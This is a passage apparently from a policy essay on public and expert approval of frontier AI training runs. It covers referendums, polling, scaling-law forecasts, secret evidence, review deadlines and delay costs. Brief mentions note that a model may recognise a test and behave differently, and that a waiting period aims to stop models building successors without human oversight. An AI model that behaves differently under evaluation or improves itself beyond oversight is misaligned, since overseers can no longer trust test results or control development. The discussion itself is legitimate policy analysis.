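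Congress could not copy the Finnish procedure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. Congress could instead require a new law to approve each run. But it passed 274 laws in 2023 and 2024, an average of 137 a year, and 36 approvals a year would increase that number by more than a quarter.

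A local veto would suit AI no better than the 50-mile rule for reactor hearings would. Developers can also train many models in one data centre, so a town that approved the building would usually have no later chance to object to a particular run.

### Local votes on data centres

No electorate appears to have voted on a training run, but Americans have begun to vote on data centres. In 2025 local councils made most decisions about data centres. That August, Tucson's council unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer continued its plans outside the city limits.

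The first US anti-data-center referendum was held on 7 April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Vantage Data Centers is developing a $15 billion AI campus with OpenAI and Oracle. According to WFMD, 66% voted to require the city to get voters' approval before giving a developer more than $10 million in tax incentives. The measure restricts future projects (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

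Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went further in June. Its voters banned data centres throughout the city by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote can lift the ban (Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). The ban stopped at least one project that was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In Wrightstown, Wisconsin, voters overwhelmingly said no when asked whether the village should support large data centres (NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say no to data center development*).

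The threat of a referendum is sometimes enough to change policy without a public vote. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data centre rules were too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum. The council voted four to two to repeal the rules instead of sending them to the ballot (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026)).

These results are weak evidence of how people would vote on a model. Supporters of the Monterey Park measure talked about air quality, drinking water, health and electricity rates. Someone who wants AI to advance faster could still vote for the ban because they want the building to go elsewhere. The votes do show that campaigners can put a named AI project before voters within months, and that opponents of a well-funded industry can win easily.

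### What polls can and cannot predict

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace (margin of error 2.9 points). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither, which is one reason people might prefer a referendum to a vote in Congress.

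Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, although Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

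None of these questions asked people to allow or forbid a run. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, so many of the 64% might approve the example run if it came with outside testing. Center for AI Policy's *Support for Licensing* (2023) cites a 2023 poll with a somewhat closer question, in which 55% favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA approves drugs, though this question was still about a regulator rather than a public vote.

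Opinion also shifts once a campaign draws attention to a proposal's costs. In October 2016 a Swiss poll found 57% in favour of limiting the life of the country's nuclear plants. After opponents warned about electricity imports and compensation for the owners, 54% voted against the limit. A Politico poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar shift within a single interview. Support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% at $50. Supporters of the example run would presumably campaign on cancer drugs and China, and opponents on bioweapons and jobs. A poll taken before the campaign can't show which arguments would persuade more people.

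Undecided voters add to the uncertainty because they often vote no, whatever the question. Suppose 42% of voters favour the example run, 38% oppose it, and three-quarters of the remaining 20% vote no. If the question is whether to approve the run, approval loses by 53% to 47%. If the question is whether to ban it, the ban loses by 57% to 43% and the run goes ahead. The legislature that writes the question would therefore decide the outcome.

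### Can voters judge a training run?

Few voters would read a developer's application, and most could not check its forecasts. The usual reply is that they don't need to do either. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals on car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles and found that those who knew little about the proposals but knew which one the insurance industry supported voted much like those who had studied them.

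Voters can also make fairly fine distinctions. In 1990 the Swiss approved a ten-year ban on new nuclear plants and, on the same day, rejected a proposal to close the existing ones. Sacramento's voters similarly chose a trial over immediate closure.

Shortcuts of this kind would be less reliable for a training run. Everyone knew that insurers wanted higher profits, but AI companies ask for regulation while also lobbying against it. A rival developer might oppose the example run because it was dangerous or because it would produce a better product. Voters would need a source they trusted, which could be a citizens' assembly. Voters are better placed to decide how much risk to accept in general than to judge whether a forecast for day 40 is sound, which favours votes on rules rather than on individual runs.

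### Campaign money

A developer with $720 million at stake can afford a large campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and 59% voted for it. In 2012 a California proposal to label genetically modified food had 61% support in a September poll. Opponents, mainly food and seed companies, spent about $46 million, while supporters spent $9 million. The proposal lost in November with 48.6% of the vote.

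Governments in the United States can do little to limit spending on referendum campaigns. The Supreme Court ruled in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that a state could not stop companies from spending money on them. A legislature could still require disclosure and give public money to the poorer side.

Money does not guarantee victory, as the vote in Monterey Park shows. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups are much better at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. A developer would therefore have a better chance if opponents had to win a vote to stop a training run than if the developer had to win one to start it.

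### How often people would vote

Separate national votes would be expensive. California's 2021 vote on whether to remove its governor cost about $200 million, or $9 per registered voter. At that rate, a national vote would cost about $1.6 billion, more than twice the computing bill for the example run. Adding the question to an existing election would be far cheaper, but federal elections take place only every two years.

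The Swiss reserve up to four days a year for national votes. If Americans did the same and voted on all 36 runs, each ballot would contain nine. Few people would study nine applications, and many would probably vote the same way on all of them or stop voting.

The signature requirement would reduce the number of referendums. Swiss opponents have forced votes on roughly 7% of the laws they could challenge, and at that rate Americans would vote on two or three runs a year. The rate for AI could be much higher, because a national organisation opposed to all frontier training could collect signatures against every run. Parliament can vote more often, but its members would be just as tempted to follow their party without reading the file.

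### How final the result is

Austria's refusal has lasted almost half a century, but other results have not lasted. After Sweden's advisory vote in 1980, parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010, but that year it voted to allow replacements instead. In Bern, 51.2% of voters supported a new reactor in February 2011. The Fukushima accident began 26 days later, and by the end of May the Swiss government had decided against building any new reactors.

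A developer that lost a vote on the example run could reduce its compute by 5%, rename the model and apply again. The law would have to bar similar applications for a set period unless the developer showed an important change, such as better security. Finland's two votes were nine years apart, but in AI the question might become irrelevant within a year.

An approval needs limits too, because voters would give it before anyone had seen the model. Sacramento addressed this by scheduling a second vote after a trial period. Nobody could organise another referendum between two checkpoints of a training run, so the original ballot would have to specify which test results require the regulator to stop the run.

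## What the deciders could know and what must stay secret

Voters or a board can name the test results that should stop a run only if someone can forecast what the model will be able to do. Specialists can forecast only part of this before the model is trained, and lay people depend on the same evidence. Some of what developers and governments know would help attackers, so secrecy limits what either group may see.

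### What scaling laws predict

Developers derive the scaling laws behind their forecasts from many smaller training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants estimated from the small runs. With the exponents that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 (a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), ten times the compute cuts the avoidable error by about 30% if it is divided in the best way between more weights and more data.

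Such forecasts can be very accurate. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final error from runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But accurate forecasts require care. When Lourie and colleagues tested combinations of training settings on small models, they could estimate a reliable scaling law with 256 combinations at each model size, but not with 16. Even then, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to much larger models.

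An approver cares more about particular abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or followed no trend. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentage may differ for frontier models. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes such scores as hard to predict reliably, particularly for abilities that appear suddenly, because smaller models all perform about equally badly on them.

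A jump can happen when a task has many steps. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and the model must complete all of them. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. At 90% per step the attack works 12% of the time, and at 98% it works 67% of the time. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would have had little warning. Testing each step separately helps, but only if the testers already know the steps.

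Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies showing that training after pretraining often draws out hidden abilities, so models with similar compute can differ widely in what they can do.

Recent models have departed from the trend in both directions. xAI's Grok 4 was less impressive than its record compute suggested, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6 by the equivalent of several normal releases, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model, was only about a month's progress ahead on a broad index of capabilities, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic may have built it mainly for internal research. A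 board that looked only at the broad index would have missed the model's research ability, which mattered most.

### An honest forecast for the example run

Before the example run, the developer could predict the average error within a narrow range. For tests on which its earlier models had improved steadily, it could predict a range of scores, such as the 30 to 45% for cyberattack skill that it gave in its application. For skills that its earlier models lacked, it could honestly offer only probabilities. It might estimate a one in ten chance that the finished model could break into a well-defended network unaided, and include the reasoning of forecasters who disagreed. It should also publish how its previous forecasts turned out.

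The forecast would be more reliable if the run reused known data and methods. Lourie and colleagues draw on evidence that models with the same average error, trained on the same data, end up with the same abilities, even if nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. A board should therefore ask how much the new data and methods differ from the last model's.

Tests at checkpoints reduce how far a developer has to extrapolate to forecast the outcome of a run. From an experiment with a thousandth of the compute, the developer has to extrapolate by a factor of 1,000. The factor falls to 2.5 with a checkpoint from day 40 of the example run, and to 1.25 with one from day 80.

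Suppose, as before, that one run in 20 would produce a dangerous model, and that a checkpoint test catches four in five of those runs and gives a false alarm on one in ten of the others. After a clean result, the chance that this run is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2%. After an alarm, it rises to about 30%, which would justify the board in pausing the run for closer testing but not in concluding that the model is dangerous. A clean result would be less reassuring early in the run, since a pretrained model has not yet learned to act. Testers can partly correct for this by giving a copy of the checkpoint some reinforcement learning in the skill that worries them.

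Tests can leave specialists unsure even about a finished model. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Its models had already mastered most of the relevant tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the published evidence inadequate, partly because the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, in part because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes.

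People deciding whether to approve a training run can't rely on evidence from months of public use, because the model hasn't been trained yet. Specialists would interpret the test results better than a citizens' assembly could, but both would face much the same uncertainty.

### Sorting the file

The information in an application falls into four classes, which need different treatment.

| Class | Examples for the example run | Who is harmed by a leak |
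|---|---|---|
| Publishable facts | Total compute, dates, most test scores, past incidents, the results that would stop the run | Hardly anyone, though the developer may be embarrassed |
| Trade secrets | The model's design, data sources and training methods | The developer and its investors, and the public if a careless rival uses the methods |
| Hazardous findings | Ways around the safeguards, help with weapons, software flaws that nobody has repaired | Anyone an attacker might choose |
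| Classified material | Intelligence on plans to steal the weights, the government's own weapons tests | Intelligence sources, and the public if an enemy learns what officials know |

The developer usually decides which label applies. In its markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the grounds for redaction could cover almost anything, and that the proposed audits would not check what a company had left out. The Institute suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes.

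Trade secrets have a weaker claim to protection than the two classes below them, because a legislature can decide that the public's interest outweighs the company's. Since 2007, for example, American law has required drug companies to post the results of many clinical trials.

The same kind of finding can be harmless or dangerous, depending on who relies on the technology it affects. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish them with little danger.

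### The dispute over cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

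*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and AI companies had been talking privately since the summer about using AI to break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, asked them to pause the research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important results first.

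The first public warnings, on 2 December, were hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA described "a significant threat" in its own notice, but found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other federal bodies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

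The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants companies to disclose such findings carefully but not to slow the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that a system becomes trustworthy through open attempts to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research, which would also stop them from judging the danger independently.

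If Americans had voted in November on training a stronger successor to these models, they would have known nothing about the findings. They could have learned most of what they needed from one sentence saying that unreleased models can find weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day. The companies published about that much on 5 December without revealing a method. Even that sentence makes a search more attractive to attackers, because they know there is something to find. But it also lets banks and software makers start replacing vulnerable systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish doing so in the first half of 2027.

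### Redacted reports and outside reviewers

The simplest way to handle secret evidence is to publish a report with passages removed and let a trusted outsider read the whole text. Anthropic did this for its report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, removing text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR read the full version and found five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It judged that none of the five passages would have added much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one with little downside. The public can check METR's published reasoning but must trust its account of the missing text. Sometimes the public knows even less about what was removed, as when Anthropic withheld an entire appendix and its title from its February risk report.

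The reviewers also depend on the companies. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, though it removed nothing. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to disclose its information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. A law could forbid vetoes and silent withdrawals. It could also give evaluators access to training pipelines as well as finished models, as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes.

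Voluntary reports can still be candid. Anthropic's August report revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some contractors' chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But outsiders cannot force a company to disclose what its report leaves out. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three security incidents, the Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered questions about which models and dates the review covered, or whether there had been other incidents.

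### Closed sessions and cleared members

A board or citizens' assembly could instead hear the secret parts in private. American courts often do this with trade secrets, after lawyers and experts agree not to use or repeat what they learn. The public could still check who attended, which subjects they discussed, how members voted and the reasons they published.

Regulators may deny opponents a hearing on secret evidence. In 2006 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider the effects of a terrorist attack on a planned storage site for spent fuel at Diablo Canyon in California. The commission used secret material in its study and refused a local group a closed hearing on it. The court upheld that refusal in 2011. To prevent this, a law on training runs would need to guarantee at least one critic access to closed hearings.

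Members of an assembly chosen by lot would need security clearances to see classified evidence. Investigators can take months to grant a clearance, and they look at debts, drug use and foreign relatives. Excluding people on those grounds would make the assembly less representative. The public could at least check how many people the investigators had excluded and how the final group differed from the population.

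Jurors in American criminal trials do not need security clearances, even when prosecutors show them classified documents. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can also let prosecutors replace a document with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. An assembly deciding whether to approve a training run could work mostly from summaries, with a judge checking them against the originals.

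Summaries are also safer because they can leave out hazardous details. Members need to know how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but they do not need the instructions. If each person who sees a hazardous finding has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 0.9% for a nine-member board and about 9.5% for a 100-member assembly.

### Special advocates

In some British deportation cases, the government relies on secret evidence that neither the person facing deportation nor their lawyer may see. Since 1997, a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, has been able to read it and argue on the person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person without permission, and so may never hear an innocent explanation. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights and then the House of Lords ruled that the government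 must tell people facing detention or severe restrictions at least the gist of the case against them.

The public advocate proposed for licensing hearings could do the same job for a training run. The ban on communication would matter less, because the advocate would mostly need to question technical experts, some of whom could also have clearances. The public could read the gist and see whether the advocate had objected. For a finding like December's, the gist might be that the model can find weaknesses in widely used cryptography and that replacing the affected systems will take until the middle of next year. The advocate should also be able to ask a judge to order a fuller summary.

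### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has decided cases on secret evidence for almost half a century. Its judges rule on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States, and usually hear only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 they approved almost 34,000 applications and rejected 11. They were less lenient than these figures suggest. The presiding judge told Congress that the court's scrutiny had led to substantial changes in about 24% of applications over three months in 2013.

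The judges were less able to discover errors in an application. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general looked for the files that should have supported 29 applications. Four files were missing, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported facts. The department later concluded that few of the errors mattered, but the court had approved the applications without knowing about them.

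The court had also secretly accepted a reading of the law that let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013. Two years later an appeals court heard from the programme's opponents and ruled that the law did not allow it. Congress then told the surveillance court to appoint outside advisers in cases that raised new or significant legal questions, unless the judges thought it inappropriate, and required the government to release important opinions, with redactions where necessary. The public can now read those opinions and see how many applications the court grants, changes and refuses each year, but still can't check the facts in a particular case.

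The NSA's review of AI models has fewer safeguards. VandeHei writes that it is in some ways "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. No statute appears to require an outside adviser, a published opinion or even a yearly count of refusals. An approval process for training runs should have all three, and it should always publish the rules it applies, even when the evidence in a case has to stay secret.

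### The secret impact statement

In the 1970s the US Navy planned ammunition bunkers at West Loch, Hawaii, that could hold nuclear weapons, but would neither confirm nor deny that it intended to store any there. Local groups sued because the Navy had not published an impact statement covering a nuclear accident. An appeals court ordered the Navy to write a hypothetical one, describing the effects of storing nuclear weapons without admitting any plan to do so.

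The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons, it had to study the effects, but it could keep the study internal because the information was classified. A court could not establish whether such a proposal existed without exposing the secret, so the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case". The public could not check the Navy's compliance either, including whether anyone had written the study.

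Agencies can usually do better by putting the classified parts in an annex and publishing the rest. This would suit the example run because its existence is not secret. The hypothetical statement is also a good idea for AI, although the court did not require one. An agency could describe what would happen if a model of this size could break common encryption, without confirming that any existing model can. People could then say how much of that danger they would accept.

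### Can people consent to what they may not know?

Secrecy seems to leave supporters of public approval with a dilemma:

1. People can consent to a run only if they know the facts that matter to the decision.
2. Publishing some of those facts would put people in danger.
3. So either the public decides without those facts, or only the few people who know them decide.

The first premise is true, but it requires less than it may seem to. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing how to perform it, provided the surgeon explains the serious risks and the alternatives. Voters likewise need to know how large a danger is, who is exposed and what precautions the developer will take, but not the method of attack. They can also consent when the model's abilities are uncertain. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug accept a risk that nobody can measure, but researchers must tell them so.

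The second premise covers less than companies and governments tend to claim. Four of the five redactions METR examined protected Anthropic's business, not the public. Many hazardous findings also become safer to publish with time. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Most of the example run would be over by then, so publishing after such a delay could not inform the vote on that run. It would still let people judge, before the next vote, whether the deciders had served them well.

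That leaves a smaller number of facts that matter to the decision but are too dangerous to publish in any useful form. Supporters of an assembly with security clearance would say that 50 people chosen by lot can consent on everyone's behalf, much as a jury convicts in the public's name. This is a reasonable answer if the public has approved the procedure and can tell whether it works. The surveillance court's record shows that people can't tell this from a low number of refusals alone. They would also need an advocate's objections, audits of the secret evidence, and the release of the full file after a fixed period, unless a judge extended that period.

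A stricter rule would deny public approval to any run if the developer or the government will not even outline the danger on which the decision depends. The run would then have to wait unless officials authorized it in their own name and took responsibility. Some useful runs would be delayed, and officials might use the exception too often. But the rule would give developers and the government a strong reason to publish a summary, and December's announcement about cryptography shows that a few sentences can be enough.

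## How long a decision takes and what waiting costs

Advocates, judges, auditors and the people who make the decision all need time to deal with secret evidence. Whether a developer can wait depends on how quickly frontier AI advances and how far ahead the developer plans.

### The pace of releases and the length of runs

新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) lists 14 flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. The average gap between Anthropic's releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two months apart. At that rate it could release nine more Opus models in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)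 cites a METR estimate that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago.

Developers start large runs less often than they release models, because they make many new models by training old ones further. Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* reports that the training data for Opus 5 ends in May 2026, less than three months before its release. A new 100-day run would not fit in that gap, so Anthropic probably started from weights it already had or trained for less time.

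Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, which runs could reach in 2027, because a longer run would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and methods. As runs get longer, a fixed review period adds proportionally less time. A sixty-day review would add 60% to the example run but 22% to a nine-month one.

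### The example run on a calendar

Suppose the developer applies on 4 January 2027 and wants to start training on 1 July. The run would then end on 8 October. If every procedure also began on 4 January, the decisions would arrive as follows.

| Procedure | Time needed | Decision | Before 1 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing citizens' panel | 30 days | 3 February 2027 | Yes |
| Board review with a deadline | 60 days | 5 March 2027 | Yes |
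| Board review at the pace of Britain's embryo authority | 4.5 months | Mid-May 2027 | Yes |
| Referendum the law requires | 4 months' notice, then the next voting day | Early June 2027 | Yes |
| New citizens' assembly | 23 weeks | 14 June 2027 | Just |
| Referendum forced by petition | 100 days longer | Late September 2027 | No |
| Parliamentary vote at Finland's pace | 18 months | July 2028 | No |
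| Full impact statement | 2.2 years | March 2029 | No |

We assume 30 days for the panel, 60 for the board with a deadline, and eight weeks to recruit the assembly. We base the other durations on precedents. A short supplement to a yearly impact statement, with 30 days for comment, could be completed as quickly as the board's decision.

The Finnish figure is the time from the application for a fifth reactor in November 2000 to the vote in May 2002. Parliament needed only the last four months, so a legislature could meet the July date if the government finished its study quickly. The petition is a harder problem, because a run that started on schedule would be almost over by the time people voted.

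Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so they could apply for approval earlier to leave room for slower procedures, but their evidence would then be older. At the pace of Opus releases, a developer could release two or three newer models between January and July, and its forecasts rely heavily on the latest model. It could file the stable parts of the plan early, such as the data centres and the security of the weights, and update the test results and forecasts a month before training starts.

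### What a day of waiting costs

At $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $7.2 million a day. A 60-day wait would cost $432 million, or 60% of the example run's computing budget.

The developer would lose that much only if the chips did nothing. They could instead answer customers' requests, run experiments or give an existing model more reinforcement learning. If other work recovers a share u of the chips' rental value, the hardware cost is:

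days × $7.2 million × (1 − u)

A 60-day wait costs $216 million when u is 50% and $43 million when u is 90%. An expected wait costs less than an unexpected one, such as a pause at a checkpoint, because the developer has time to line up other work. If false alarms stopped one in ten safe runs for ten days and the chips sat idle, each pause would cost $72 million, an average of $7.2 million per safe run, or 1% of the budget.

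The rental price doesn't include the business a developer loses while it waits. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the cloud company Vercel showing that use of a model falls by half in about six weeks. If that decline continued at the same rate, a model whose successor came 60 days late would keep only 37% of its traffic by the end of the delay. This estimate is pessimistic because many customers normally leave a model for the same company's next one, and some of them would stay if it weren't out yet.

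Delay also postpones any benefits from the model. In September Amodei wrote about losing a father to a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Suppose the example run's model would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. A 60-day delay would mean about 1,640 more deaths. To justify that loss, a review would have to lower the chance of a million-death accident by more than 0.16 percentage points. The real loss is probably smaller, since clinical trials take years and a rival's model might help find the same treatment.

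### Amodei's outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier developer would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that states could still pass stricter laws in most areas.

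The government could also use a "well-defined administrative process" to block releases and internal training that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". This power would be a veto and would not require developers to get approval first.

The speed limit is a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not object to all use of AI in AI research, and notes that companies have long used models for routine work such as filtering data.

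The wait comes after training, so it would not leave the chips idle. For the example run, it would begin on 8 October and end between 7 December and 6 January. That is long enough for a board or a standing panel to examine the finished model before it is used to help build another, but too short for a newly recruited assembly to do so.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve,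 and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

If the delayed run were the size of the example run, six weeks of idle chips would cost $302 million. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic is giving up. One reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but one day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

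### Is 60 days too little or too much?

Some critics think the waits are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate their effects. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. They suggest a trade-off, because a developer that can do more useful work during a wait loses less by waiting, but the wait also slows AI less.

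The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström and Lifland both want AI development to stop for now, so they judge a wait by how much it slows the field. A review, by contrast, only has to last long enough for people to reach a good decision. If they refuse, the refusal can last as long as necessary.

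David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big labs can absorb its fixed costs but that it cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Most of those businesses would not be affected, because Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Waiting for approval could still favour the largest developers. A company with many products can use 100,000 chips for other work, but a newcomer that has rented them for its first model may have to pay the full $7.2 million a day while it waits. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by reviewing first-time applicants before others.

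Sacks would rather discipline companies through product liability than through approvals, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Lawsuits do not delay a training run, but they come only after the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval a passage in which Amodei says he wants both liability and regulation.

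### Rivals abroad

Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 60-day delay could therefore use up a sixth to a third of the lead. If American developers waited 60 days with every generation and Chinese developers never waited, the lead would be gone after three to six generations. A single impact statement that took 2.2 years would last longer than the entire lead.

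This calculation assumes that each day of delay shortens the lead by a day. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers, who can train on the answers of American models, slowed down too. The United States can also restrict the supply of advanced chips, and Amodei supports three bills for that purpose.

A delay can even protect a developer's lead if the time is used to secure the model's weights, because a rival that steals them catches up at once. For a developer nine months ahead, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by more than about 16 percentage points. Anthropic gave security as one of the two main reasons for its own delay.

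An international agreement would remove much of the problem. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Lifland also thinks a slowdown of many years would probably need an agreement with China, but wants the United States to pause first to show it is serious.

Competition is a strong argument against an approval procedure that takes years, but a much weaker one against a review that fits between planning and the start of training, because such a review need not delay an approved run. Refusing a run would still give up some of the lead over competitors, and the people deciding would have to weigh that loss against the danger of the run.

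### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long a review can take. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them. The merger can then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop it.

If the developer of the example run took 45 days to answer such a request, the process would last 105 days and end on 19 April. Stopping the clock removes the developer's reason to answer slowly. But officials could gain time by asking for documents they do not need, so the developer should be able to ask a judge to restart the clock.

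A board also needs enough staff to meet its deadlines. If it made 36 decisions a year and each took 60 days, it would have about six cases open at any time, or about ten if each took 105 days. A board with enough staff for only three cases at a time would either miss its deadlines or rush its decisions.

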